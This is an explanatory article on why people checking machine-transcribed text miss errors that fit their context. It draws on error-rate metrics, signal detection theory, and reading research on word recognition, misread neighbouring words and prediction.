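# Why people miss plausible errors when they check machine-transcribed text

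## What is a person doing when they check a machine transcription?

Machine transcription turns a picture of a page into text that people can search, edit or listen to. Archives use it on typewritten records and old books, publishers of braille and audio editions use it on PDFs, and offices use it on letters and invoices. The software makes mistakes, so somebody usually reads the output before anyone relies on it. Whether that person notices a mistake depends a good deal on how well it fits the surrounding text.

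Suppose a scanned letter contains this line:

> Please deliver forty chairs to the north hall by 8 May.

Here are three transcriptions of it, each with one wrong character.

| Transcription | Kind of error |
| --- | --- |
| Please deliver forty cbairs to the north hall by 8 May. | Nonword error: the result is not a word |
| Please deliver forty chairs to the north hail by 8 May. | Clashing word error: a real word that does not fit its sentence |
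| Please deliver forty chairs to the north hall by 6 May. | Fitting word error: a word, name or number that makes sense in its place but differs from the source |

A person who has only the transcription can detect that "cbairs" is wrong and guess "chairs", and so can a spell-checker. A spell-checker accepts "hail" because it is in the dictionary. A reader notices that error only by following the sense of the sentence, and can then probably work out that the word should be "hall". Nothing in the transcription shows that "6 May" is wrong, because the date is well formed, the request is reasonable, and a letter that really asked for delivery by 6 May would look exactly the same. The reader can find out that the customer wrote 8 only by checking the scan.

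These classes depend on where an error occurs, so the same slip can fall into different ones. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) gives two Vietnamese lines in which the software made the same substitution of one accented letter for another. In one line it turned the word for "being" into the word for "worthy", and readers judged that they could recover the original from the sentence. In the other it turned Tấm, the heroine of the tale *Tấm Cám*, into Tám, which is also a Vietnamese name, and readers judged the original lost. Names and abbreviations are generally hard to classify. In another of the paper's examples, an agency's acronym, AGFD, came out as ACFD. Neither string is in a dictionary, but for a reader who doesn't know the agency, the error behaves like a fitting one.

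Whether a person notices an error also depends on what they already know. A caretaker who knows that the north hall does not open until 7 May might query a delivery by 6 May, but a typist hired for the afternoon would not.

### Two kinds of software

Optical character recognition (OCR) is software that turns an image of text into characters. People also use the name for the task itself, but from here on it means engines that work mainly from the shapes of letters. Older engines cleaned up the image, cut it into single characters and classified each one by features that engineers had designed, according to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026), a study of documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship. Newer engines learn from transcribed examples and can skip the cutting, but most still analyse the layout, locate the text and recognise it in separate stages, so a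 mistake at one stage carries into the next. OCR errors typically come from confusing similar shapes. For example, EasyOCR, an open-source engine, produced "bv" for "by" in Nguyen and Zang's data.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) outlines its usual parts: a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a connector converts those features into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the text. Each token therefore depends on both the image and what the model has learned about which words tend to go together. That knowledge helps where the scan is faint, but it can also lead the model to write a word that reads well and is not on the page, such as "has" in place of "had". Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), who tested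 VLMs on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic in *Reading or Guessing?*, describe the result as fluent text that the page does not support. A fluent substitution is a fitting word error that a model writes in place of what is on the page.

It is tempting to conclude that OCR garbles and VLMs substitute. As a tendency this is roughly right, but it is not a clean split. An OCR engine that mistakes an 8 for a 6 leaves the same "6 May" as a VLM that filled in a likely date. Gardella and colleagues separate the two by cause: taking a worn "e" for a "c" is a recognition error, while producing plausible text that the image does not support, or that it contradicts, is a hallucination. That is a sensible distinction for someone repairing the software. A person holding the transcription can't make it, because the string on the page is identical. And when Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026),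 in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, compared a general VLM with TrOCR, a model built specifically for text recognition, on eighteenth-century English print, both left many errors that were real words. The share of such errors did not clearly tell the two apart. (TrOCR also generates its text piece by piece, so this says less about engines that work from letter shapes alone.)

### With and without the source

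Copy-only proofreading means looking for errors in a text without consulting the document it was made from. Source comparison means checking the text against that document. Either can miss an error such as "6 May", but for different reasons.

When a person proofreads a transcription without the original page, the text may contain no sign of an error. Reading it slowly, aloud or again the next day won't help if the line still makes sense. Sometimes the transcription is even better English than the page. For *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, the DAISY Consortium, which promotes books that blind people can read, put a 317-page Canadian inquiry report through nine conversion tools. The report contains the typo "enable theme to provide", and Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 changed "theme" to "them". That is an error for anyone who needs a verbatim record, but a proofreader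 without the page would, if anything, prefer the altered version.

In source comparison, the evidence needed to catch an error is normally available. Gardella and colleagues found that in most of the substitutions they collected, the image was clearly legible where the model went wrong. But the checker must still find the matching place in both documents, read what is actually printed in each, remember one reading while looking at the other, and notice that they differ. A lapse at any of these steps lets the error pass.

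Comparison also depends on having the right source. The DAISY Consortium started from the text embedded in the PDF, which it assumed was correct, and found that Gemini's version differed from it in 3.34% of words. Most of those differences were faults in the embedded text, such as "COvID" for "COVID". The testers then checked by eye against the printed page, which is also how they confirmed plausible errors that various tools had made: Highway 2 for Highway 4, the surname Mac for Mae, and "dentist" for "denturist" (a separate occupation). Someone who didn't know the case and read only the transcription would miss all of these. A program found them by comparing the versions word by word and listing the disagreements, so the exercise doesn't show how many an unaided reviewer would have caught.

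Sometimes even the scan doesn't show what the correct text is. Gardella and colleagues found that most of the VLMs they tried still produced words where microfilm damage had left no readable text. A checker with the scan can tell that nothing on the page supports those words, but not what the typist wrote.

### What error rates count

Developers usually report the quality of a transcription as a character error rate (CER) or a word error rate (WER). To compute CER, a program lines up the transcription with a correct reference text and finds the smallest number of single-character substitutions, insertions and deletions that would turn one into the other. It then divides by the length of the reference:

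CER = number of character edits ÷ number of characters in the reference

WER is the same calculation on whole words. The line about the chairs has 55 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, and 11 words. Each of the three transcriptions contains one wrong character in one wrong word, so each has a CER of 1/55, about 1.8%, and a WER of 1/11, about 9.1%. Neither figure measures whether a reader could spot the error. WER can even be higher for an error that is easier to spot. If the software drops a space and produces "northhall", which anyone would see and fix, the transcription is missing two words of the reference and WER doubles to 2/11.

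Nguyen and Zang propose to keep the CER calculation but replace the count of one per edit with a severity between 0 and 1. Their scale has five levels, and it comes close to the classes above:

- 0: a surface change, such as a capital letter.
- 1: a nonword that the reader can easily repair.
- 2: a valid word that sits oddly in its sentence.
- 3: an evident error whose original the reader cannot recover. Their example is "23th floor" for "13th floor", where the ending gives the mistake away but 23rd and 20th are as likely as 13th.
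- 4: a change that fits the context and gives no sign of error, such as a meeting at 8pm that the source puts at 3pm.

As Level 3 illustrates, noticing an error is different from knowing the correct reading. A proofreader who has only the copy may notice an error but still need the source to correct it.

A language model assigns the severities, and in a sample of 80 to 87 single errors per language they correlated with human ratings at 0.81 in English, 0.66 in Vietnamese and 0.82 in Chinese. The raters had the reference text beside the transcription, with the differing characters marked, so they judged how bad a known error was and didn't have to find it. The correlations therefore don't show that readers miss level 4 errors. For whole transcriptions, a version of CER that ignores capitals, spacing and punctuation tracked readers' ratings about as well as the new score did, or better. CER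 is therefore still a decent measure of how good a transcription is, but it doesn't indicate which errors a checker will notice.

### How to score a checker

Scoring the checker requires different measures. The hit rate is the share of real errors that the checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the checker flags. The hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a person who flags every word catches every error.

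Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the standard way of combining the two, which comes from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each item gives the checker an impression of wrongness, stronger or weaker, and that the checker flags the item when the impression passes some threshold. Errors give stronger impressions on average than correct text, but the two ranges overlap. The measure d′ (d-prime) is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

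d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A checker who flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct items has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. A d′ of 0 means that the checker cannot tell errors from correct text.

A more suspicious checker might have 95% hits and 20% false alarms. The sum is 1.64 + 0.84, again about 2.5, so this person is no better at telling errors from correct text and just has a lower threshold. They catch more errors, but in 1,000 correct words they also raise about 200 needless queries, against the other checker's 50. Distinguishing threshold from ability also matters for choosing remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change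 in their threshold, and the remedies this has led to would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at telling faulty items from sound ones.

The formula separates ability from threshold only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, which can't be tested with a simple flag-or-pass task. False alarms can also be very rare in proofreading, and a rate of exactly zero makes z infinite. A common repair is to count half a false alarm instead of none. With no false alarms among 200 correct lines, the rate becomes 0.5/200, and a checker with 80% hits gets a d′ of about 3.65. With no false alarms among 20 correct lines, the same checker gets about 2.80. Comparisons of d′ between small experiments therefore need some care.

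The measure also puts the limit on copy-only proofreading in exact terms. A reader of the copy sees "6 May" whether the letter had a 6 or an 8, so the chance of flagging it is the same in both cases. The hit rate equals the false alarm rate, and d′ is 0 at any threshold. A nervous reader who flags every date will catch this one along with all the correct ones. (That may still be a good habit, if the flag sends somebody to the scan.)

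### The claim about reviewers

People who work with VLM transcriptions often believe that reviewers catch garbled text but miss fluent substitutions. Gardella and colleagues, for instance, write that fluent output creates a "misleading impression of correctness". They examined the models' output but did not test reviewers, so their claim about people is only a reasonable conjecture.

A reviewer who has only the transcription can't catch a wrong word that fits everything they know, which is true without any experiment. Experiments are needed for errors the reviewer could catch, either because the word clashes with something they know or because they have the scan to compare. Do reviewers miss these errors more often than garbled text, and by how much? If so, why would someone with the scan open beside the transcription miss a wrong date when the correct one is legible on the page?

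## Why are letters easier to see inside words, and does that hide errors?

The best-known experimental finding about letters and words is the word superiority effect. When a word appears for about a twentieth of a second, people identify its letters more accurately than the letters of a random string, and often more accurately than a letter shown alone. This doesn't support a common explanation of missed errors, that practised readers take in whole words and barely look at the letters.

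James McKeen Cattell first observed that letters are easier to see inside words in Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig, and he reported it in 1886, as Grainger (2024) recounts in *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*. For the next eighty years, nobody could be sure whether people saw more of a word or only guessed better. A person who catches the T, L and E of TABLE can fill in the rest from knowing English, but can't do the same with TJQPZ. Memory was another possible cause, because people can remember a word as one item instead of five separate letters.

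### Reicher's experiment

Gerald Reicher in 1969 and Daniel Wheeler in 1970 independently published experiments that deal with the guessing problem. A trial goes like this:

1. A string such as WORD appears very briefly.
2. A patterned mask, made of strokes like those in letters, replaces it and cuts short whatever processing is under way.
3. Two letters appear for one position, say D and K for the fourth, and the person chooses the one that was there.

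WORD and WORK are both words, so knowing English doesn't help someone who saw only WOR choose between D and K. People can't prepare either, since they learn which position matters only after the string has gone. In the comparison trials, they choose between the same two letters after seeing either a single letter or a nonword that would remain a nonword with either choice. McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, point out that the single-letter trials also answer the objection about memory, since it is hard to see why one letter, once seen, should be easier to forget than a letter in a word.

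The size of the effect depends on the viewing conditions. In a 1973 experiment that McClelland and Rumelhart use as their test case, with a bright display and a patterned mask, people chose correctly 80% of the time for letters in words and 65% for letters surrounded by number signs, where guessing would give 50%. With a dim display and a blank mask, the scores were 78% and 73%. The experimenters set the display time separately for each viewing condition, so only the gaps are comparable. Mezrich (1973) found a 6.1% advantage for words over single letters, which disappeared when people, before choosing, had to say aloud what they had seen. In *Don't words come easy?* (Starrfelt, Petersen and Vangkilde, 2013), people did better with words than letters when shown one item at a time, but better with letters when shown several at once. A page of text shows hundreds of words at once and has no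 mask, so it is very different from the conditions that produced the 15-point gap.

The effect persists when a word mixes capitals and small letters, so it does not depend on the word's familiar outline. It also extends to pronounceable nonwords such as REET and MAVE. Many studies have found that people identify letters in these nonwords better than letters in unpronounceable strings, and three found that people identify those letters better than letters shown alone. The advantage therefore can't come from a mental store that holds only whole words and works by exact match.

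Jordan, Akkaya and colleagues (2024), in *The Reicher-Wheeler paradigm in word recognition research*, object that several recent studies claim to use Reicher's method but leave out the choice between two equally plausible letters. When James Johnston removed that choice and had people simply report the letter, the advantage for words became considerably larger, presumably because of guessing. Researchers use the choice to exclude the effect of guessing, but a person checking a transcription has no such safeguard, and guesses that fit English spelling lead them to read "cbairs" as "chairs".

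### The interactive activation model

McClelland and Rumelhart explain the word advantage with a network that has levels for visual features (strokes), letters and words. Each word has a node, and so does each letter in each position. A node's activation is a number that rises with evidence for its letter or word. Consistent nodes have excitatory connections, so a T in first position raises the activation of THE. Inconsistent nodes have inhibitory connections, so THE lowers the activation of BOY. Letters activate words, and active words send activation back to their letters. This feedback makes a letter in a word easier to identify.

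In each time step, a node i first adds up its input from other active nodes:

nᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ eⱼ − Σₖ γᵢₖ iₖ

Here eⱼ and iₖ are the activations of its excitatory and inhibitory neighbours, and α and γ are the strengths of the connections. The input then changes the node's activation aᵢ:

new aᵢ = aᵢ − θ(aᵢ − rᵢ) + εᵢ

where εᵢ = nᵢ(M − aᵢ) if the input is positive, and nᵢ(aᵢ − m) if it is negative.

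The middle term pulls the node back towards its resting level rᵢ at a rate θ. The factors in εᵢ keep the activation between a maximum M and a minimum m. In the simulations M is 1, m is −0.2 and θ is 0.07. Letters rest at 0. Words rest between −0.05 and 0, with common words highest, so common words start with a small lead.

McClelland and Rumelhart's own example is the word WORK with a damaged last letter. The first three letters are clear. In the fourth position the visible strokes fit both K and R and rule out everything else, including D. Suppose that ten features have registered there, all common to K and R. Each feature contributes 0.005, so both letters get an input of 0.05. Suppose also that both have reached an activation of 0.2, and that WORK, the only word that fits all the evidence, has reached 0.3. The connection from a word to its letters has strength 0.30, so K gets another 0.09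 and R gets nothing, because WORR is not a word. After one step:

R: 0.2 − 0.07 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.226

K: 0.2 − 0.07 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.8 = 0.298

The gap between K and R keeps growing. R levels off where its input balances the decay, at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.07), or about 0.42. Once WORK reaches 0.8, K rises toward about 0.81. In the published simulation, K also approaches 0.8 and R stays well below it, so a person asked for the last letter would say K.

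That is a sensible way to read a worn page, but it leads to predictable errors. If the damaged word were really the surname Worr, the network would still read the last letter as K. A checker looking at a faint scan of that name may well do the same, and then conclude that the scan matches a transcription that says "Work".

In this model, feedback from words mostly settles doubtful letters and seldom overrules a clear one. A feature that contradicts a letter counts thirty times as much as one that supports it, so one clashing stroke outweighs thirteen matching ones. MAVE at first activates sixteen words, including HAVE, GAVE and SAVE. HAVE sends some activation to H, but no single word becomes very active, and the strokes of the M usually suppress H. The same words support the actual letters A, V and E, which explains why letters are also easier to see in pronounceable nonwords.

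The simulation gave 81% for letters in words and 66% for letters among number signs, against the measured 80% and 65%. The close match is less impressive because McClelland and Rumelhart had searched at length for connection strengths that would fit a set of experiments, including this one. For the dim display, the model gave a gap of 10 points, while the experiment had found 5.

### Accounts without feedback

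A model can produce a word advantage without feedback. The one in *An Activation-Verification Model for Letter and Word Recognition* (Paap, Newsome and colleagues, 1982) starts from measurements of how often people mistake each capital letter for every other. When PORE is shown, its correct letters have strengths of 0.54, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.39. A word's strength is the geometric mean of its letters' strengths (the fourth root of their product), which is 0.53 for PORE. Any word above 0.24 becomes a candidate, and the six candidates here are PORE, PORK, GORE, BORE, LORE and POKE.

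When a person has to choose between R and K for the third letter, five candidate words have R and only POKE has K. Weighted by strength, that gives 1.583/1.825, or an 87% chance of choosing R. The person decides from the words, which usually identify a letter better than partial evidence about the letter does, and the letters themselves get no boost. When the input is EPRO, no word passes 0.24, so the decision has to rest on the letters.

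Paap and colleagues' model adds a second stage for print that people can see clearly, without a mask. The reader compares the candidate words with the print one at a time and accepts the first that fits well enough. Words related to the context come first, and the rest follow in order of frequency. The model describes a plausible way to miss an error, though it was not meant as a theory of proofreading. If the reader accepts a loose fit, they can settle on a common word that suits the sentence before considering the word actually printed.

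Bayesian models treat the same problem as a calculation of probabilities:

P(word | features) ∝ P(features | word) × P(word)

In the damaged WORK, the visible strokes are equally likely whether the last letter is K or R, so the result depends on the second factor, which is practically zero for WORR. The probability of each letter is the sum of the probabilities of the words that contain it. In 1989 Dominic Massaro pointed out that the original interactive activation model failed to fit some results that a simple calculation of this sort fits easily, and McClelland has since acknowledged this.

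If words change how their letters look, a misread letter may look right however often the reader checks it, but if words only sway the reader's decision, a second look can still find the correct letter. Jordan and colleagues cite brain-imaging work in which seeing letters in a word seems to strengthen the brain's representation of them. This favours feedback, but people's answers in Reicher's task fit either account.

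### Words misread as their neighbours

In the word superiority effect, people see letters better when they are in words, so the effect doesn't show that words hide their letters. Taken alone, it implies that the wrong letter in "north hail" should be slightly easier to make out than the wrong letter in "cbairs". Reicher's participants never had to judge whether a letter was wrong, so their results don't show whether people would notice the error.

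Readers can miss an error when they mistake a word for a similar one. Psychologists call two words neighbours if they have the same length and differ in one letter, as "hail" and "hall" do. Slattery (2009), in *Word Misperception, the Neighbor Frequency Effect, and the Role of Sentence Context*, tracked the eyes of 32 students as they read sentences at their own pace. Some sentences contained a fairly rare word with a much more common neighbour, such as "brunch", whose neighbour is "branch". Others had a control word without such a neighbour, such as "buffet". In the sentence "Due to the freezing rain, the brunch was postponed a week", "branch" would fit just as well until the words "was postponed a week". In another sentence, about the food at the brunch, "branch" never fitted.

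Slattery counted how often readers looked back at the word from later in the sentence:

| Text before the word | Word with a common neighbour | Control word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The neighbour would fit | 21.0% | 11.3% |
| The neighbour would not fit | 8.8% | 6.5% |

On the first look, readers paused on both types of word for about 230 milliseconds, so most of them apparently noticed nothing unusual until the sentence stopped making sense. Slattery takes the gap of almost ten points in the first row as a minimum estimate of how often people misread the word. When readers paused on the word only once during the first pass, they later went back to it 22% of the time, against 9.4% for controls. When they paused two or more times, the figures were much closer, at 12.6% and 10.8%.

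These readers noticed their mistake because the rest of the sentence contradicted it. A proofreader who misreads "north hail" as "north hall" gets no such warning, because "hall" fits the sentence. This inference follows closely from Slattery's result, but Slattery planted no errors and asked nobody to look for any. Checkers can also misread the source. If the page has "brunch" and the transcription has "branch", the checker may read the transcription correctly and then misread the page as "branch".

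This misreading seems to depend more on people's threshold for recognizing a word than on their eyesight. In 2000, Kenneth Paap and others ran Reicher's task with choices in which the wrong letter made a more common word. Slattery reports that people misread the rarer word about 12% of the time, and that in a signal detection analysis, the errors came from where people set that threshold, with no loss of sensitivity. Showing them the rarer word beforehand almost eliminated the mistake.

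Harris, Rich and Rigby, in *Contextual constraint and lexical competition*, question whether looking back is a sign of misreading. In many of these experiments the contradictory text comes directly after the critical word, so readers may have identified "brunch" correctly but needed extra time to suppress "branch". When Harris and colleagues put neutral words in between, they found signs of delay before anything had contradicted the neighbour. They still expect that readers sometimes misread the word and sometimes are slow to suppress its neighbour. Reading aloud gives more direct evidence of misreading. In a 2016 experiment by Gregg and Inhoff, which Harris and colleagues describe, people spoke the common neighbour in place of the rare word 6% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 1% of the time. Johnson and Slattery (2024), in *Processing difficulty while reading words with neighbors*,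 tested another explanation, that such words take more effort and leave less attention for the next one. They found no sign of this and again favoured misidentification.

Evidence on neighbours in English has been mixed, and a 2006 study by Christopher Sears and others found little or no effect. Where the effect appears, it often depends on the sentence. *Sentence Context Modulates the Neighborhood Frequency Effect in Chinese Reading* (Yao, Slattery and Li) found the same in Chinese. The 10% figure applies to words that Slattery picked for their common neighbours, in sentences written to fit both the word and its neighbour, so the rate in ordinary text must be far lower.

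### Letters missed in "the"

Some evidence that words conceal their letters comes from a different task. Alice Healy asked people to read a passage and mark every instance of a letter such as t. They missed it more often in "the" than in longer, less common words such as "rather", a pattern called the missing-letter effect. In an experiment reported in *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions*, readers detected the letter e in 79.4% of content words (nouns, verbs and the like), 72.6% of function words such as prepositions, and 67.0% of cases of "the". False alarms were about equally rare for content and function words, at around 4%, so the difference isn't just a reluctance to respond to function words.

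Healy's explanation, as Greenberg, Koriat and Vellutino (1998) summarise it, is that readers process letters, words and phrases in parallel. They recognise a very familiar word so quickly that they move on before they have finished processing its letters. This is compatible with the word superiority effect because the tasks were different. Reicher's participants looked at one item and knew they would be asked about a letter, whereas Healy's were reading for meaning and looked for letters as a side task.

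The evidence is mixed on whether people miss letters in common words simply because they give those words less attention. In 1985, Proctor and Healy had readers look either for the letter T or for a pair of dots printed under a letter. Koriat, Greenberg and Goldshmid (1991) report that readers missed the T more often in common words but found the dots equally well in common and less common words, which counts against inattention. However, they also mention evidence for it: the eyes make longer jumps when they approach "the" than when they approach a three-letter verb.

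The result in their review most relevant to checking is from Haber and Schindler, who found in 1981 that readers also missed spelling errors more often in function words than in content words of the same length and shape. Function words can matter in a transcription ("has" for "had", "or" for "of"), and readers seem to examine their letters least. Even in "the", though, people found two out of three.

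### Letters in the wrong order

Swapping two letters in a word disturbs readers less than replacing them, so "stduent" is easier to read as "student" than "stobent" is. The interactive activation model can't explain this because it ties each letter node to a position. In that scheme, CLAM shares two letters with CALM, the same number it shares with CHUM.

Choi and Gordon (2013) studied letter swaps that produce another real word. Their display showed one word in the corner of the reader's eye and could replace it with another as the gaze crossed an invisible line. Readers often skip a word they have recognised from the corner of the eye. They skipped a word more often if it had appeared earlier, even when the display showed only its swapped-letter neighbour, which made no sense in the sentence. After skipping the neighbour, they took longer to move on from the following word. Choi and Gordon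 conclude that the eyes move on once a string passes as a word, before the reader has settled whether its meaning fits. That order is unhelpful for a proofreader, although the delay means that readers did register the misfit to some extent.

The order of the letters inside a word matters, although a scrambled passage that has circulated online for years claims that only the first and last letters need to be in place. People can read the passage because its short words can hardly be scrambled and most of its longer ones can be unscrambled in only one way, which the sentence helps them find. Rebecca Johnson, who studies swapped letters, titled her dissertation "The quiet clam is quite calm", which contains a counterexample. "Clam" and "calm" have the same letters and the same first and last letter, so a reader can tell them apart only by the order of the letters in between.

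## How far do readers predict the next word?

A sentence that helps people unscramble one word also helps them predict the next. If readers relied mainly on such predictions, this would largely explain missed errors, because people would often be reading their own guesses instead of the print. Kenneth Goodman, an American education researcher, proposed something close to this in his 1967 article "Reading: A Psycholinguistic Guessing Game".

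Goodman argued that skilled readers pick up "the fewest, most productive cues" and guess the rest, usually correctly, rather than identifying every word precisely. As children become better readers, he thought, they need fewer cues from the page. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, note that he also applied this view to misprints. A proficient adult can reread their own paper and miss the same misprint every time, which Goodman thought would be a mystery if readers processed each word systematically.

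### What eye movements show

Huang and Staub judge Goodman's conception "mostly, if not entirely, incorrect", based on fifty years of eye tracking. In reading, the eyes move in jumps and take in text during the pauses between them, called fixations, which last about a quarter of a second each. Skilled readers fixate about two thirds of the words on a page, and the words they skip are mostly short. *Eye movements and word skipping during reading* (Rayner, Slattery and colleagues, 2011) cites a 1976 finding that readers skip three-letter words about 67% of the time and words of seven or eight letters only about 20% of the time.

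Readers also look longer at rare words than at common words of the same length, which is hard to explain unless they identify the words they look at. When a word doesn't fit its sentence, they tend to slow down almost at once or look back.

Goodman's claim about skill has also held up poorly. Slattery and Yates (2018), in *Word skipping*, tracked the eye movements of 92 American students, some of them poor readers, and tested their reading and spelling. The better readers relied less on context, in that a word's predictability made less difference to how long they looked at it. A common explanation is that people who know spellings less well need more help from the sentence. If that is also true of checking, weaker readers should be more likely to accept a wrong word because it fits. The study didn't test this, because the students were reading for meaning and had no errors to find.

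### Measuring predictability

Researchers usually measure a word's predictability by its cloze probability, the share of people who give that word when shown the beginning of a text and asked what comes next. Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), in *Prediction in reading*, use the example "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a ...". If 90 of 100 people answer "kite", its cloze probability is 0.90.

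Rayner and colleagues tested how predictability affects the reading of words of different lengths. They wrote 54 pairs of sentences, each with two versions of the first sentence and the same second sentence. For example, "He just couldn't seem to tell the truth about anything" followed either "Gary had become a compulsive liar" or "Gary had some mental health issues". The word "truth" was much easier to predict after the sentence about lying. Ninety-three students supplied the cloze responses. Another 28 read the sentences silently for comprehension while a tracker recorded their eye movements.

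| Target word | Cloze probability | Skipped on first pass | Never looked at | Time on the word, if not skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–6 letters, predictable | 0.70 | 36% | 33% | 211 ms |
| 4–6 letters, unpredictable | 0.14 | 28% | 21% | 222 ms |
| 7–9 letters, predictable | 0.77 | 22% | 20% | 213 ms |
| 7–9 letters, unpredictable | 0.17 | 18% | 15% | 231 ms |
| 10–12 letters, predictable | 0.75 | 18% | 17% | 222 ms |
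| 10–12 letters, unpredictable | 0.13 | 10% | 8% | 246 ms |

Predictability had reliable but small effects, raising first-pass skipping by 4 to 8 percentage points and shortening the time on a word by 18 milliseconds on average. Even though the sentences led most people to expect one particular word, readers still looked directly at about two thirds of the short expected words and more than four fifths of the long ones. Ordinary text is much less predictable. Rayner and colleagues also chose common words to get enough skipping to study, so their skipping rates are higher than usual.

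The column for words that readers never looked at matters most for checking. Readers seldom went back to an expected word they had skipped, so they usually saw its letters only out of the corner of the eye.

### Do readers skip a word on a guess alone?

In 1985 David Balota, Alexander Pollatsek and Keith Rayner tested whether expectation is enough to make a reader skip a word. They used a display like Choi and Gordon's, which could change a word just before the reader looked at it. When the sentence led readers to expect "cake", they often skipped the word if the letters ahead spelled "cake", and about as often if the letters were the similar-looking "cahc". When the letters ahead looked quite different, the extra skipping disappeared. As Huang and Staub put it, readers may guess the next word, but they do not skip it unless what they glimpse agrees with the guess.

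The letters may have to match the expected word quite closely for readers to skip it. In 2005 Denis Drieghe, Rayner and Pollatsek changed a single letter near the end of an expected word, for example showing "livor" for "liver". Readers skipped "livor" no more often than strings that looked nothing like "liver". Rayner and colleagues suggest that this result differs from the 1985 one because monitors had improved, so readers in 1985 could not see the letters as clearly. This explanation is a guess. If it is correct, people who check a transcription on a blurred or cramped display will miss more errors that look like the expected word, because they can't see the letters clearly enough to notice the difference.

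Long words are a partial exception in Goodman's favour. Readers can identify letters only up to seven or eight positions to the right of where they are looking. Just before the students skipped a word of ten or more letters, their eyes rested about four letters short of it, so they could have identified only about its first four or five letters. They must have assumed the rest from context and the word's length. A reader could therefore miss a wrong ending on a long expected word, such as "restaurants" for "restaurant". But the table shows that readers skipped long words only 18% of the time even when they were expecting them, which limits how often this can happen.

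Readers can also skip a word that the context rules out. Slattery and Yates describe a 2013 experiment by Bernhard Angele and Rayner in which people skipped "the" even where it did not fit the sentence. Angele and Rayner suggest that recognizing a short, very common word may trigger the skip automatically. Here the word's familiar form matters more than whether it fits the context, the opposite of what Goodman's theory implies.

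How often readers skip words is a poor gauge of how much they predict. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* compared explanations of eye movements across three large datasets. A simple model that used only a word's length and its distance from the previous fixation explained far more of the skipping than predictability and the letters glimpsed ahead did. Predictability and those letters explained more of the time readers spent on words than the simple model did.

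### Surprisal

Cloze probability works badly for unlikely words. If none of 93 people supplies a word, its probability might be one in a thousand or one in a million. Language models, which assign a probability to every possible next word, avoid this problem. Researchers usually convert the probability into surprisal, measured in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word given context)

A word's surprisal rises by one bit each time its probability halves. If, after "Please deliver forty chairs to the north", a reader gives "hall" a probability of 1/2, "wing" 1/4 and "hail" 1/1,024, the words' surprisals are 1, 2 and 10 bits.

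The logarithm matters because it leads to a testable prediction. If reading time fell in proportion to probability itself, a word with a chance of 1 in 100 and a word with a chance of 1 in 10,000 would take almost equally long to read, since both probabilities are close to zero. If reading time rises in proportion to surprisal, the difference in reading time between those two words should equal the difference between the first word and a word the reader was certain of, because each pair differs by about 6.6 bits.

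In 2013 Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy combined a language model with two large sets of reading data and found that reading time varies with the logarithm of a word's probability, across probabilities that differed by a factor of a million. Cory Shain and colleagues again found a logarithmic relation in 2024, using six datasets and several language models. Readers are apparently sensitive to differences in probability even between words that hardly anyone would guess. This is difficult to explain if they predict one word and are either right or wrong.

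Surprisal helps the checker when a word error clashes with its context. In the example, "hail" has nine more bits of surprisal than "hall", so a reader who sees it correctly should slow down. But a fitting word error may have no extra surprisal. If a reader thinks every day in May is equally likely, "6" and "8" each have a probability of 1/31 and a surprisal of just under 5 bits. The wrong date should then take no longer to read than the right one.

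When a VLM writes "has" for "had" because "has" is likelier in that place, the error has lower surprisal than the correct word. If the reader's expectations resemble the model's, they may read the error faster than they would have read the original. This is an inference, because none of these studies used machine transcriptions.

### Do readers predict particular words?

Readers process expected words more easily, but that doesn't prove they had those words in mind beforehand. They may just find a likely word easier to identify, or easier to connect to the sentence, once they see it. To separate these possibilities, researchers look for signs of prediction before the word appears.

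Katherine DeLong and colleagues tested this in 2005 with the sentence about the breezy day. English uses "a" before "kite" and "an" before "airplane", so a reader expecting "kite" should find "an" slightly surprising. They recorded the N400, a brain response that is larger when a word's meaning is harder to process. It was smaller for more predictable nouns, as expected, but also for more predictable articles, before the noun had appeared. Since "a" and "an" mean the same thing, DeLong and colleagues concluded that readers had anticipated the noun itself or at least its first sound.

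Later studies have mostly failed to repeat the result. In 2018 Mante Nieuwland and colleagues reported a replication by nine laboratories, which confirmed the effect on the noun but not on the article. Wong and colleagues mention another failed replication and a later study that supports the effect, and advise caution. They add that English has few rules of this kind, and cite evidence that readers predict specific words in Dutch and Spanish, where an article or adjective has to match the gender of its noun. The English test is also weaker than it looks, because "an" can still lead to "kite", as in "an old kite".

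Another well-known experiment tracked what people looked at while they listened. Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide showed listeners a picture of a boy, a cake and several inedible objects. When listeners heard "The boy will eat", they looked at the cake before hearing the word "cake", and sooner than they did after "The boy will move". They were clearly anticipating something. But as Wong and colleagues point out, the picture had already narrowed the possible answers to a handful, which a page of text doesn't do.

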